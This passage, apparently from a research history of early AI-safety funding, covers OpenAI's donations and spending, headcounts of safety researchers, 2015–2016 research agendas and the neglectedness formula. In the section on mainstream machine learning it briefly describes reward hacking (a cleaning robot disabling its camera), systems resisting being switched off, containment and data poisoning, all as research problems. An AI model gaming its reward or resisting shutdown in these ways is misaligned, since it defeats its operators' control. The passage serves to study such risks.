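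Altman and Brockman had originally planned to raise $100 million. In a statement about its dispute with Musk, OpenAI (2024) published a November 2015 email in which he called for "a much bigger number than $100M to avoid sounding hopeless". He suggested announcing $1 billion and added, "I will cover whatever anyone else doesn't provide." The $1 billion figure was therefore partly meant to make OpenAI look like a serious competitor, and it was never a budget.

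The nonprofit's tax filings, collected in ProPublica's *Openai Inc*, show how much money arrived (in millions of dollars):

| | Contributions | Expenses |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 13.8 | 11.2 |
| 2017 | 33.2 | 28.7 |
| 2018 | 49.9 | 51.5 |
| 2019 | 33.6 | 3.3 |
| 2020 | 2.7 | 13.0 |
| **Total** | **133.2** | **107.8** |

Contributions to OpenAI's nonprofit came to 13% of the pledge, and in 2021 they fell to $3,066. The nonprofit's surplus for 2016 exactly equals its net assets at the end of that year, so it must have started the year with no net assets. The pledge therefore adds nothing to payments in 2015. The nonprofit's expenses for 2019 and 2020 are a poor measure of OpenAI's research, because OpenAI moved its staff into a new for-profit subsidiary in 2019.

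The launch statement was fairly accurate about spending, which came to 9% of the pledge in the first three years. But donors never gave most of the remaining money. By 2017 the founders had concluded that building AGI would take far more money than they could raise from donations. In 2019 Microsoft put $1 billion, the same amount as the original pledge, into the for-profit subsidiary, but as an investment in return for a share of the profits.

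### Who paid

Musk gave about $38 million, or 29% of the contributions. The details are in *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (FindLaw), a January 2026 ruling in his lawsuit against OpenAI. He gave $5 million a quarter in 2016 and 2017, until he suspended these gifts during an argument over the organisation's future. He also paid $12.7 million in office rent until September 2020, more than two years after he left the board.

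Musk has given a higher figure, tweeting in 2023 that he had donated about $100 million (Fortune (2023)). When OpenAI's lawyer questioned him about this in court, he argued that his money and other contributions, including his reputation, were together worth more than $100 million (Ruwitch (2026)). His name probably helped OpenAI recruit researchers and attract donors. But his 2015 email, taken literally, made him responsible for the missing $867 million.

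Most of Musk's money reached OpenAI through donor-advised funds, the same arrangement FLI had used for his grants. When it asked the judge to dismiss his claims, OpenAI (2025) argued that he had never donated cash to it, because the funds owned the money by the time they passed it on. Who owned the money matters for the lawsuit but not for a history of funding, since nobody in the case could point to an instance where an intermediary had failed to pass his money on.

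The other backers are harder to trace because donors can give to an American nonprofit without being publicly named. TechCrunch (2023) found that Altman had lent OpenAI about $3.8 million and then forgiven the debt. Y Combinator's research arm gave nothing, according to TechStory's summary of the same investigation. In 2018 OpenAI hoped to raise $100 million but raised half of that. The Verge's *Musk suspended his quarterly donations in 2017* lists the main donors that year, and only Hoffman's foundation and Amazon Web Services match names from the launch statement. Good Ventures, one of the new donors, funded a $30 million grant that the Open Philanthropy Project had recommended in 2017.

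### Safety in the founding emails

Musk's lawsuit made many of the founders' emails public. In May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop people from developing AI, and that if it was going to happen anyway, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". A month later he proposed that the mission be to build the first general AI and use it to empower individuals, which he called "the distributed version of the future that seems the safest". He added that "safety should be a first-class requirement" (*OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*).

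The founders were clearly worried about safety, even before a lawsuit gave them a reason to appear so. But their main answer was to change who built AGI and who benefited from it. In his emails, Altman presented the project as a race against Google, which meant building the technology quickly. The emails mention research on keeping a powerful system under control only as a general requirement.

The public documents contain even less about risk. The word "safety" does not appear in the launch statement, although it contains a warning that human-level AI could do enormous damage "if built or used incorrectly". The certificate of incorporation gave OpenAI's specific purpose as funding the research, development and distribution of AI technology.

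The founders also discussed whether their plan might be dangerous. Shortly after the launch, someone sent Musk an essay arguing that if OpenAI published everything, a careless group could use the results to build an unsafe system. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, replied in January 2016 that it would make sense to become less open as AGI came closer, and that "open" meant sharing the benefits, to which Musk answered "Yup". They took the objection seriously, but their answer left OpenAI to judge when publishing had become too dangerous.

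### The number of safety researchers

Farquhar's spending estimate for 2015 implies just over two full-time safety researchers at DeepMind, Google Brain and OpenAI combined. According to his post on AI Impacts, DeepMind had three or four by the end of 2016, most of whom had just arrived. OpenAI and Google Brain apparently had between 0.5 and 1.5 full-time positions each. The three companies together therefore had at most seven safety researchers, about as many researchers as MIRI alone employed.

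OpenAI spent $11.2 million in 2016. Its safety work cost between 1% and 4% of that if each researcher cost $300,000 a year, the rate Farquhar assumed for company researchers. His rate may be too low for OpenAI, which paid its best-known scientists far more. Ilya Sutskever received $1.9 million, more than MIRI's whole budget, and Ian Goodfellow received $808,243. One and a half researchers at Goodfellow's salary would have cost 11% of OpenAI's spending that year.

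DeepMind's proportion was probably smaller still. It spent £200 million on staff in 2017. Even if its safety team had tripled in size that year, the team would have cost only a little over 1% of this at Farquhar's rate.

These headcounts are rough because Farquhar relied on anecdotes about hiring and conversations with researchers. They also capture little of the occasional work by people with other jobs, such as the paper on safe interruption that Laurent Orseau of DeepMind wrote with FHI's Stuart Armstrong. But safety research would have to be many times larger than Farquhar thought to make up most of the companies' work.

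### Whether the money counts

People who wanted to reduce risk could reasonably see OpenAI as the largest effort of its kind. Holden Karnofsky did in 2016, when he wrote in an Open Philanthropy Project post that Musk was now concentrating on OpenAI "and its efforts to mitigate potential risks". If the best protection against a dangerous AGI is for a careful nonprofit to build it first, then every engineer's salary helps reduce risk, and the number of safety researchers matters much less. Musk and the Open Philanthropy Project, who had both named AI risk as a concern, provided about half of all donations to OpenAI, assuming that Good Ventures had paid its whole grant by 2020. In 2016 alone, OpenAI spent $11.2 million, compared with Farquhar's figure of $6.56 million for the entire field.

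Company money can be called the largest risk-motivated spending before 2016 only if the total is based on pledges. OpenAI had received almost nothing by then, and DeepMind's biggest early investor wanted AI to arrive sooner.

The argument also depends on OpenAI remaining a careful nonprofit. Musk doubted the structure even before the launch. In a November 2015 email, which OpenAI published in another statement about the dispute, he wrote that an ordinary company with a nonprofit alongside it would probably be better. Within two years all the main founders were discussing a for-profit arm. By early 2023 Microsoft had agreed to invest $13 billion in what had become a commercial laboratory, about a hundred times the $133 million from donors that had helped start it.

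That is good evidence that the gifts sped up OpenAI's work, but weaker evidence that they sped up AI as a whole. Google already owned DeepMind, whose program AlphaGo beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016, a decade earlier than experts had predicted. Microsoft might also have funded another laboratory instead. Still, the founders set out to give Google a serious competitor and succeeded, which probably made some difference to the pace.

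Musk testified in 2026 that he had been a fool to give OpenAI "free funding to create a startup", according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk calls himself a fool for giving OpenAI $38 million*. But his complaint is mainly about profit and secrecy, and he owns a competing AI company. The trial did not settle whether the founders had broken their promises to him, because the jury found in May 2026 that he had sued too late, and the judge accepted this (OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026)). Musk said he would appeal.

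Tallinn's change of mind is more persuasive because he was criticising his own strategy. "Plan A failed," he told Semafor in 2023, disappointed that the laboratories he had funded would not support a pause in AI development. He had once offered to pay for safety research at OpenAI but gave it no money. He later led a $124 million investment in Anthropic, which he considered the most safety-conscious laboratory, though he worried that another competitor would speed up development.

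Farquhar was right to count only the companies' safety staff in a total for risk reduction research. Donors' intentions help explain why they funded OpenAI, but most of their money paid for work on making AI more capable. Someone who believes that a careful laboratory reduces risk by building advanced AI first can add OpenAI's other spending on a separate line, with zero for 2015 and $11.2 million for 2016.

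## What mainstream machine learning already covered

Many computer scientists worked on problems that matter for AI risk without considering themselves AI risk researchers. In 1994, for example, Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni wrote that society would reject autonomous agents unless there were "some credible means of making them safe". They wanted to turn Isaac Asimov's first law of robotics, that a robot must not harm people, into something a program could follow. By 2015, researchers had written extensively about some of the problems that worried funders but had published almost nothing on others.

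### The four headings of the 2015 priorities

Stuart Russell, Daniel Dewey and Max Tegmark wrote the research priorities document that accompanied the Future of Life Institute's open letter. They divided the technical work into verification, validity, security and control, and discussed each separately for existing kinds of systems and for systems that might surpass people at most cognitive tasks.

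Verification means proving that a system has certain properties. Researchers had already verified seL4, the core of an operating system, by checking it mathematically against a formal specification, which gave a strong guarantee against crashes. AI systems are harder to verify because designers know only part of the environment the systems will work in, and because a system that learns can change after the proof. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Jacob Steinhardt, August 19, 2015* (2015), Steinhardt said that computer scientists could verify only simple requirements, such as that a number stays within a certain range. They lacked the mathematics to state complicated requirements about the real world, and he thought too few people were working on this.

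Validity is about whether the requirements were the right ones. A verification proof has the form "if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then the system's behaviour satisfies requirements ψ". It offers no protection if φ is false or if ψ isn't what people wanted. Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook describes a robot vacuum cleaner whose goal is to clean up as much dirt as possible. If it can also empty its container, it will repeatedly dump the same dirt and clean it up again. A proof that it maximises the dirt collected would still be correct.

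Software engineers already knew that a correct specification can be harder to write than correct code. In AI, the main existing approach to this problem was inverse reinforcement learning, which Russell proposed in 1998 and developed with Andrew Ng in 2000. It infers what people want by looking for a reward (a score to maximise) that would explain their behaviour. Many rewards fit the same behaviour, and a reward of zero for everything fits any behaviour, so researchers have to add assumptions to choose between them.

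Security means preventing people from manipulating a system. Computer scientists had long studied how to detect intruders and analyse malicious software, and by 2010 some were studying attacks on machine learning itself. An attacker can corrupt the data a program learns from, or find inputs that a trained program misjudges, as spammers do with spam filters. For more capable systems, Russell and the other drafters added containment, which means keeping an AI system with unwanted goals from affecting the outside world.

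Control means keeping people in charge once a system is running. Engineers had studied for decades how to divide tasks between people and automatic systems such as autopilots, and self-driving cars raised the practical question of when the car should hand control back to the driver. But a very capable system, unlike an ordinary car, might resist being switched off so that it could finish its task. Researchers call a system without this tendency "corrigible", and this work did not show how to build one.

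The drafters found much less to cite on advanced systems. They cited 12 works on short-term verification, nearly all of them ordinary computer science, but only four on long-term verification: two early essays on superhuman machines, a MIRI report, and a preprint about systems that reason about their own soundness.

### The five areas suggested by Amodei and Steinhardt

GiveWell's advisers Dario Amodei and Jacob Steinhardt named five areas that were closer to the machine learning of the time. The first was helping systems learn values instead of having programmers write them by hand. Besides inverse reinforcement learning, they mentioned weakly supervised learning, in which a program learns from partial hints. For example, a language program might learn grammar partly from the hint that sentences contain at least one noun on average. Value learning could use similar hints where people can't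 judge every action.

They also wanted better calibration, meaning that a system's confidence matches how often it is right. A forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on 70% of the days when she predicts a 70% chance of rain. Statisticians had studied calibration long before modern machine learning, but it remained a practical problem. Speech recognition systems that had learned from clean recordings made many mistakes on noisy ones, often with high confidence.

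Researchers had also long aimed to make programs' decisions easier to understand. Programs that prove theorems or use explicit rules to solve problems can show the steps they took, but a neural network, which learns by adjusting many numerical weights, has no such list of steps.

Robustness to new contexts had a more mathematical literature. One version of the problem is covariate shift, in which the mix of cases changes but the right answer for each kind of case stays the same. Suppose a medical program learns from records in which 10% of patients are over 70, and a clinic then uses it where half of them are. If *p*₀(*x*) is the share of cases of type *x* in the training data and *p*\*(*x*) is their share in the clinic, researchers can give each training case the weight

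*p*\*(*x*) / *p*₀(*x*).

Each older patient then counts 0.5/0.1 = 5 times, and each younger one 0.5/0.9 ≈ 0.56 times. If only 0.1% of the training patients were over 70, each would count 500 times, and the result would depend on a few people. The method also fails if older patients need different diagnoses in the new clinic, and the program can't check this without diagnoses from that clinic.

The last area was better user interfaces. Existing work included program synthesis, in which a person gives a few examples of inputs and outputs, then picks from programs the computer suggests to fit them. The computer may take the examples too literally. Long Ouyang, an FLI grantee, proposed fixing this by using research on how people interpret each other's hints.

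### Where the existing research ran out

The most careful survey of the existing work came in June 2016. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, described five ways in which a machine learning system could cause accidents, using the example of an office-cleaning robot, and reviewed earlier research on each:

| Problem | Example | Earlier research |
|---|---|---|
| Safe exploration | While trying out ways to mop, the robot puts a wet mop in an electrical outlet | The most of the five |
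| Distributional shift | It learns to clean in an office and then works in a factory | A large amount |
| Scalable oversight | People can check only a few of its decisions about what to throw away | Less |
| Reward hacking | It gets a reward for seeing no mess, so it disables its camera | Little |
| Side effects | It knocks over a vase because that is quicker than going around it | Little |

Researchers had worked most on problems that already made systems unreliable. A company whose speech recogniser fails on unfamiliar accents has an obvious reason to fix it, but a robot may need to be quite sophisticated before it can dangerously exploit flaws in its reward function. Amodei and colleagues suggested that this might be why so few people had studied such problems. Weld's experience fits this explanation. He had written about harmful behaviour by software agents in 1994, and in 2015 he won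 an FLI grant to help planning programs tell good side effects from bad ones.

Even in well-studied areas, such as avoiding rare disasters, many methods had not yet been tested with deep neural networks. Engineers had formally verified the American aircraft collision avoidance system, but this was often not feasible for modern machine learning. The existing literature was a good starting point, but much of it covered systems that were simpler or easier to describe than the ones laboratories were starting to build.

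### MIRI's agenda

MIRI worked mostly on questions that machine learning researchers did not ask. Malo Bourgon divided its agenda into making systems highly reliable, making them tolerate their designers' errors, and specifying the right values. In 2015 MIRI made most of its progress on reliability, through work in logic and decision theory.

One problem was logical uncertainty. Ordinary probability theory assumes that a reasoner already knows everything that follows from its beliefs, but a computer often has to act before it finishes a calculation. If a program can't output both 3 and 7, the probabilities a reasoner assigns to those two outputs should add up to at most 1. The reasoner should also notice patterns before they are proved, for example that 3 and 8 seem to turn up equally often in the digits of π. MIRI found a separate method for each requirement in 2015, but the two methods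 seemed incompatible.

Another problem was how an AI system could trust a more capable successor. Relying on the successor's proofs that its actions are safe requires confidence that the successor's proof system is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, no consistent proof system of sufficient strength can prove its own consistency. Benja Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar found a partial way around this and implemented it in a theorem prover, creating a chain of systems in which each could trust the next.

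In decision theory, MIRI studied programs that can read each other's source code. Two such programs might play a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other, but both do better if they cooperate than if they betray each other. Andrew Critch proved that many programs with limited computing power can cooperate in a single round without letting the other player exploit them.

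These topics had some counterparts outside machine learning. Game theorists had studied programs that respond to each other's code, and both Russell and Eric Horvitz had worked on reasoning with limited computing power. Fallenstein and Kumar presented their paper at a conference on theorem proving. MIRI's agenda did overlap with machine learning on the problem of learning human values, but the institute gave this problem low priority in 2015 and made limited progress on it.

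People who could judge this work were hard to find. When Open Philanthropy reviewed MIRI's research in 2016, it commissioned reviews from eight academics but got only one outside review of the Fallenstein and Kumar paper. That reviewer found the paper technically impressive. However, Open Philanthropy's advisers agreed that MIRI's agenda was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. Mainstream researchers may not work on a subject because they have overlooked it, or because they don't expect it to be useful.

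In May 2016 MIRI announced a second agenda, on machine learning, led by Jessica Taylor, but MIRI had done too little work on it for Open Philanthropy to review thoroughly. MIRI planned to split its time between the two agendas (MIRI 2016). Taylor et al. (2016) set a much stricter standard than most machine learning researchers did. They considered a solution unsatisfactory in the long term if it worked only because the system had failed to discover some fact or strategy. They also discussed guarantees that a system would make no significant mistakes after a certain period. A medical program that is wrong 1% of the time may be a very good product, but the same error rate could be disastrous in a system whose mistakes are irreversible. Mainstream research could therefore cover a topic thoroughly and still leave the part that mattered most for catastrophic risk unstudied.

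### Three tests for what counts

One can reasonably decide whether a project counts as AI risk research by the researcher's motive, by whether the topic would help with much more capable systems, or by whether the work would have happened anyway. A narrow count relies mainly on motive and a broad count mainly on topic.

"Anyway" can also mean either without one particular grant or without any money from people worried about AI risk. The table shows how six projects fare on the tests, based on the summaries that the Future of Life Institute published and the researchers' earlier work. The last two columns are guesses, because nobody can observe what the researchers would have done otherwise.

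| | Aimed at risk from advanced AI? | Useful for far more capable systems? | Likely without FLI's grant? | Likely without any funder worried about AI risk? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| André Platzer | No | Partly | Mostly | Mostly |
| Percy Liang | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| Tom Dietterich | Partly | Yes | Uncertain | Uncertain |
| Stuart Russell | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Partly |
| Paul Christiano | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Partly |
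| Benja Fallenstein | Yes | Disputed | Mostly | No |

Platzer's summary was about making cars, aircraft and robots safe. He had already built KeYmaera, a tool for proving that a machine's software and its physical movements are safe together, and had used it to analyse an aircraft collision avoidance system. *Research Projects of André Platzer* lists the FLI award alongside his other work on computer-controlled machines. He would very likely have continued this research without the award, though perhaps with less attention to systems that use AI.

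Liang's and Dietterich's projects were closer to AI risk research in topic than in motive. Neither project summary mentioned superintelligence or human extinction. Liang wanted systems to behave well in conditions their designers hadn't tested and to detect when their own assumptions were wrong. For example, a self-driving car that is reliable in ordinary weather may fail in a natural disaster. Dietterich said FLI's grant would "launch work" on dangers that designers had not anticipated. This suggests that he would not otherwise have started the project then, but he said it in the funder's own announcement.

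Russell's project easily passes the tests of motive and topic. He wanted machines to take human limitations into account when they infer what people want. For example, a machine shouldn't conclude from people's failure to cure cancer that they don't care about it. Russell had been working on inverse reinforcement learning since 1998, so some of this research would probably have happened even if nobody had worried about AI risk. In 2015, Christiano was already writing about how to control AI systems, and he would probably have continued without FLI's $50,000.

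FLI's grant for Fallenstein's project probably changed little, because MIRI's donors were already paying for similar work. But without any donors worried about AI risk, MIRI would not have existed to do that work.

A single grant therefore tends to make less difference when it goes to someone who already cares about AI risk, because those people were the most likely to do the work without FLI. A researcher like Dietterich had less reason to begin until somebody offered money for it. Grantees chosen by motive are more likely to stay focused on the risk, but funders who choose this way also pay more often for work that would have happened anyway. The best comparison for judging how much the mainstream already covered is a world without any risk-minded funders, where most of Platzer's project would still have happened but Fallenstein's would not.

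### Relabelled work

By April 2017, Open Philanthropy was somewhat more worried about proposals that were nominally about AI safety but continued work the researchers would have done anyway. It gave no examples and did not estimate how common such proposals were.

The competition's short deadlines and small grants probably encouraged this, since extending an existing project under those conditions is much easier than starting a new one. Such extensions are not necessarily dishonest. Platzer, for example, openly proposed to develop his existing tool further so that verifying AI-based machines would take less effort.

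Relabelling can still bring people into a field. A researcher who has described a project as AI safety may go to the workshops, meet people with different concerns and choose a more relevant problem next time. Open Philanthropy believed the competition had prompted researchers in neighbouring subjects to think about what they could do on safety, though it was unsure how large the effect was. Steinhardt had made a similar point about verification in 2015, saying that other researchers would probably follow up if somebody developed new ways to state complicated requirements.

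Dan Hendrycks, a machine learning researcher, later defended this approach in the Alignment Newsletter. He preferred to win researchers over with interesting problems and prestige rather than philosophical arguments. He argued that safer systems would need many small improvements, more than a few researchers "with the purest intentions" could produce. His argument is convincing for robustness and calibration, where ordinary research makes steady progress, but less so for containment or corrigibility, because researchers who care only about existing products have little reason to study systems that resist their operators.

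Platzer's later work gives the reply some support. *Safe AI for CPS*, by Fulton and Platzer, reviewed ways to apply formal verification to self-driving cars and drones that use machine learning, which is closer to FLI's concerns than his earlier research. But the spread of machine learning in cars and drones could have led him to the subject without FLI.

### How few people worked in both fields

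AI risk research overlapped with mainstream machine learning much more in topics than in people. In 2015 GiveWell found that very few researchers were dedicated to reducing these risks, and that people with substantial expertise in machine learning did very little of the work. MIRI chose its researchers for their ability in mathematics and computer science, according to *MIRI's Approach*. When Open Philanthropy reviewed MIRI in 2016, only Taylor had much hands-on experience with machine learning.

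Part of the distance was social. Open Philanthropy believed that MIRI's undiplomatic descriptions of the problem had made some mainstream researchers dismiss the problem or fear being associated with MIRI. Many researchers also wanted to discuss other things. Conn (2016) watched all four White House symposia on AI that summer and recalled in *Transcript* that speakers often insisted that the talks should cover only short-term issues.

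A few people connected the two communities. Russell and Bart Selman became advisers to MIRI in 2015, and Laurent Orseau of DeepMind worked with Stuart Armstrong of FHI. But the same names came up repeatedly. Amodei, Olah, Steinhardt and Christiano, who wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* with two others, were also technical advisers to Open Philanthropy. The paper still described the institutes as a separate "futurist community" that had not focused much on modern machine learning.

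FLI's awards did little to close this gap. GiveWell thought deep learning was somewhat under-represented among them, and only two of the 32 research project summaries mentioned it. Fuxin Li of Oregon State University studied image recognition programs that make far more errors after changes to a picture that are too small for people to see. Li wanted the programs to estimate their own confidence, so that a robot wouldn't act on a bad prediction. The other was Kaj Sotala's $20,000 study of how AI systems learn concepts. Seth Herd's project used a neural network to model motivation in the brain, but it wasn't mainly about the deep learning systems that companies were building.

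This omission was important because mainstream researchers had also done little to test existing safety methods on deep networks. FLI did indirectly support an attempt to change that, because its grant to Christiano supported him while he was co-writing *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which proposed experiments on modern machine learning systems, including some with Atari games.

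## What "neglected" meant, and whether the field was

A cause is neglected if few people work on it and little money goes to it. Neglectedness differs from importance, which is how much good it would do to solve the problem, and from tractability, which is how much of the problem extra work would solve. It also differs from room for more funding, which is how much money an organisation or field could put to good use beyond what it expects to receive. A field with a single researcher is extremely neglected, but it has no room for more funding if that person already has a salary and nobody else wants to join.

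People sometimes confused these ideas. In *Prospecting for gold* (2016), Owen Cotton-Barratt of FHI preferred the word "uncrowdedness", because "neglected" can also mean that a subject deserves more resources, which is what the criterion is supposed to help decide. Cotton-Barratt also distinguished how much the world should spend on a problem from how much good the next dollar would do. Climate change could deserve a very large budget and still be a poor choice for a small donor, because so many others already pay for work on it.

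### The three-factor formula

Effective altruists combined the three criteria by multiplying them:

good done per extra dollar = (good done ÷ % of the problem solved) × (% of the problem solved ÷ % increase in resources) × (% increase in resources ÷ extra dollars)

The three terms stand for importance, tractability and neglectedness. The intermediate quantities cancel, so the equation is true by definition, and people can disagree only about the numbers to put in. An extra $1 million doubles the resources of a field that has $1 million, but adds only 1% to a field that has $100 million.

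GiveWell and 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice to people who want to do good, first used the criteria informally. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* credits the Open Philanthropy Project with creating the framework and FHI staff with helping to develop it.

Cotton-Barratt (2014), in *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty*, arrived at a similar product from a different direction, by asking what an extra dollar is worth when nobody knows how much work a problem needs. Let *z* be the resources spent so far, and *p* the chance that researchers find a solution by the time the total reaches *y*. If each doubling along the way is equally likely to bring success, an extra dollar is worth about

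*B* × (1/*z*) × *p*/ln(*y*/*z*),

where *B* is the benefit of having the solution a year earlier and ln is the natural logarithm. *B* corresponds to importance, 1/*z* to neglectedness and the rest to tractability.

In this model, a bad guess about difficulty has a fairly small effect on the estimated value of a dollar. If the problem might need a million times the work done so far, instead of a hundred times, ln(*y*/*z*) rises from 4.6 to 13.8 and the value of a dollar falls to a third. Cotton-Barratt concluded that tractability may matter less than the other two criteria, unless the problem is probably impossible, like building a perpetual motion machine, or certainly a long way from a solution, like sending people to other stars. This helped the case for AI risk research, which was weakest on tractability. Holden Karnofsky, GiveWell's co-founder, wrote in 2016 that tractability had been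 his biggest reservation about the cause.

80,000 Hours scored tractability qualitatively until about the start of 2017, when *Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world's problems* redefined it as the share of a problem that doubling the resources would solve. Most people who called the field neglected in 2015 were therefore probably judging informally rather than using a formula.

### Logarithmic returns

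The formula gives the value of the next dollar. To value a million dollars, a donor also has to know how tractability changes as money is added. The usual assumption is that tractability and importance stay constant, so each doubling of resources solves the same share of the problem. Progress then rises with the logarithm of resources, as *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty* explains.

In *The law of logarithmic returns* (2015), Cotton-Barratt defended this assumption for fields that contain many problems, some far harder than others. Suppose ten problems cost $100,000 each to solve, ten cost $1 million each and ten cost $10 million each. Researchers who start with the easiest will solve ten for the first $1 million, ten more for the next $10 million and the last ten for another $100 million. If the hard problems are no more valuable than the easy ones, each tenfold increase in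 spending buys about the same benefit. But Cotton-Barratt warned that the pattern can break down near the beginning or end of a field, and AI risk research was near its beginning.

If a field spends *R* and a donor adds *d*, the gain is proportional to ln(1 + *d*/*R*). For an extra $1 million on top of the $1.75 million that Farquhar estimated for 2014, this is

ln(1 + 1/1.75) ≈ 0.45.

Nobody has measured how large a broad count would be, but if it came to $50 million, the same gift would give

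ln(1 + 1/50) ≈ 0.02,

which is about 23 times less. The narrow count itself later grew to this size, since *Preventing an AI-related catastrophe* puts spending on the worst risks from AI at around $50 million in 2020. On the logarithmic assumption, a donor would have had to give about $29 million that year to add as much progress as $1 million did in 2014.

The factor of 23 depends heavily on the shape of the curve. According to *Pareto-Distributed Opportunities Imply Isoelastic Utility*, Open Philanthropy used a gentler curve in 2021 to model GiveWell's returns. On that curve, the value of an extra dollar falls in proportion to spending raised to the power 0.375, compared with a power of 1 for logarithmic returns. A gift on the $1.75 million base then does only about 3 times as much as one on the $50 million base. But GiveWell mostly supports health programmes that can expand by repeating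 what already works, and returns to research probably fall faster because researchers run out of easy problems. Open Philanthropy has since treated logarithmic returns as its default for grantmaking.

A donor who changes the base also has to change the estimate of tractability. 80,000 Hours normally counts only direct work, done by people who set out to solve the problem, and gives a lower tractability score if much of the useful work is a by-product of something else. If doubling all the relevant work, from $50 million to $100 million, would remove 1% of the risk, then doubling only the $1.75 million of direct work would add 3.5% to the total and remove about 0.05%. Combining the $1.75 million base with the 1% figure would overestimate the value of an extra $1 million by a factor of 23.

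A donor therefore cannot tell from either count alone how much good a gift would do, and also has to judge whether the indirect work does the same job as the direct work. The broad count is closer to the truth for making systems robust in new conditions, where computer scientists had already done a great deal, while the narrow count is closer for keeping a system from resisting its operators, where they had published almost nothing.

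The budget and the stakes also have to refer to the same problem. 80,000 Hours warns that a carefully chosen narrow problem, such as malaria, tends to look better than a broad one, such as global health. Someone who counts only the money spent on preventing loss of control of AI shouldn't include the benefits of preventing governments from misusing it in the stakes.

### What people said at the time

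Some early judgements had no figures. Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, wrote that the risks of human extinction "remain poorly understood" despite their importance. In The Register's *Meet the man who inspired Elon Musk’s fear of the robot uprising* (2015), he said that the problem of controlling intelligent machines had been "almost completely ignored until recently". He thought world peace would also help, but found it hard to see how three more people or another million dollars would make a difference to it, so he thought money would be better spent on the control problem.

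Bostrom made a related argument to Open Philanthropy that May. He thought that if 100 talented people joined AI safety and another 100 joined AI development, the net effect would be a substantial reduction in existential risk, even if faster AI progress was itself dangerous. Safety was a much smaller field, so it would grow far more in proportion. If 20 people worked in safety and 10,000 in development, for example, safety would grow sixfold and development by 1%.

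The first published figures followed in August 2015, when GiveWell's overview put the annual budgets of MIRI and FHI at about $1 million each and judged that dedicated researchers were giving the problem very little attention. In April 2016, 80,000 Hours' *How and why to use your career to make artificial intelligence safer* described the work as "mostly neglected", with total funding "well under $10 million a year". The funding estimate was correct for any reasonable narrow count, since even the higher recount for 2015 comes to $5.6 million.

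Robert Wiblin of 80,000 Hours gave the cause numerical scores:

| | Score | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Importance | 15 out of 16 | A 1% to 10% risk of a serious catastrophe from machine intelligence within 100 years |
| Neglectedness | 8 out of 12 | $10 million a year |
| Tractability | 4 out of 8 | Doubling the effort would reduce the risk by about 1% |

A difference of two points on these scales represents a factor of ten, so adding the scores has the same effect as multiplying the criteria. 80,000 Hours treats $10 million a year as equal to 100 full-time staff. If the risk is 3%, doubling the staff would reduce it by a hundredth, or 0.03 percentage points. Each of the 100 new people would reduce the chance of catastrophe by about 1 in 330,000.

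The budget was the easiest of these inputs to check. On the same scale, Farquhar's $1.75 million for 2014 would score about 9.5, and a broad count of $50 million would score about 6.6. The 1% for tractability was a guess, and nobody had the data to improve it much. The Global Priorities Project, where Cotton-Barratt also worked, proposed to FLI a model of what extra money for AI safety would achieve. Estimating the inputs would have been a major part of the project.

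Many AI researchers thought there were good reasons for the field to be small. According to The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015), many prominent researchers found Bostrom's basic views implausible, or a distraction from AI's near-term benefits and moral dilemmas. AI systems at the time could barely guide a robot to open a door. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, had called the fear of machine intelligence a "Frankenstein complex". He had co-written the 1994 article on making software agents safe, so he was not indifferent to safety in general. These critics disputed how important the problem was, and could have accepted every figure for how little people spent on it.

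### Compared with AI research as a whole

AI risk research looks smallest when compared with the rest of AI research. AI Impacts' *Funding of AI Research* gives the 2015 budget of the National Science Foundation's AI-related division as $194.6 million. The $3.28 million Farquhar counted for AI risk research that year is 1.7% of that. The division's budget grew by $9.7 million from 2014 to 2015, about three times Farquhar's total.

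But the division also funds research on how people use computers and how to manage information. If we assume that AI received a third of the division's money, or about $65 million, Farquhar's total is 5% of that. The Future of Life Institute's *Presentation on AI Risk Status* gives about $56 million for the foundation's AI funding in 2011, but that equals a third of the division's budget that year, so it probably isn't an independent estimate.

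AI startups raised about $5 billion in 2016, roughly 760 times Farquhar's total for AI risk that year. The $5 billion figure comes from the market researcher CB Insights and includes money raised by businesses that only apply AI to fields such as advertising and health care.

These comparisons are good evidence that the AI profession gave little priority to catastrophic risk. They are weaker evidence of the value of a donation, because the formula does not include total AI spending. An extra $1 million would have increased the field's resources by the same percentage whatever the size of the rest of AI. General AI spending matters indirectly, since it may bring advanced AI sooner and some of it pays for useful safety work. If 1% of the startup money had paid for such work, that alone would have been $50 million, but nobody knows whether the right share is 1% or a small fraction of that.

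### From a small budget to a reason to give

80,000 Hours accepts that neglectedness is a good sign only if other people have ignored the problem for bad reasons. For example, few institutes try to prevent the causes of ageing, partly because many scientists think it would be very hard. AI risk research could likewise have been small because it was hopeless or because the danger was imaginary.

The usual reply is that markets and governments undervalue future generations, so even a serious and solvable problem can go without funding. AI companies also had little reason to study failures their products weren't yet capable of. Both explain the neglect without suggesting that the problem is unreal or insoluble. Etzioni's scepticism would be a good reason not to give if he was right, but a donor who thought there was a 90% chance of that would divide the expected benefit by ten, a smaller correction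 than the factor of 23 between the two bases. The reply is weaker for MIRI's work on logic, because Open Philanthropy's advisers had examined it and still doubted that it would help.

Returns on extra money also may not diminish. A commenter on *Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world's problems* gave the example of a drug that costs $1 billion to create. An extra $1 million pays for 0.1% of the drug whether the project already has $1 million or $500 million, so the project's neglectedness makes no difference. Returns can even rise at first. The Global Priorities Project considered a task with one part of unknown difficulty and another that predictably takes 1,000 units of work, so nobody can finish the task with fewer than 1,000 units, however lucky they are with the first part.

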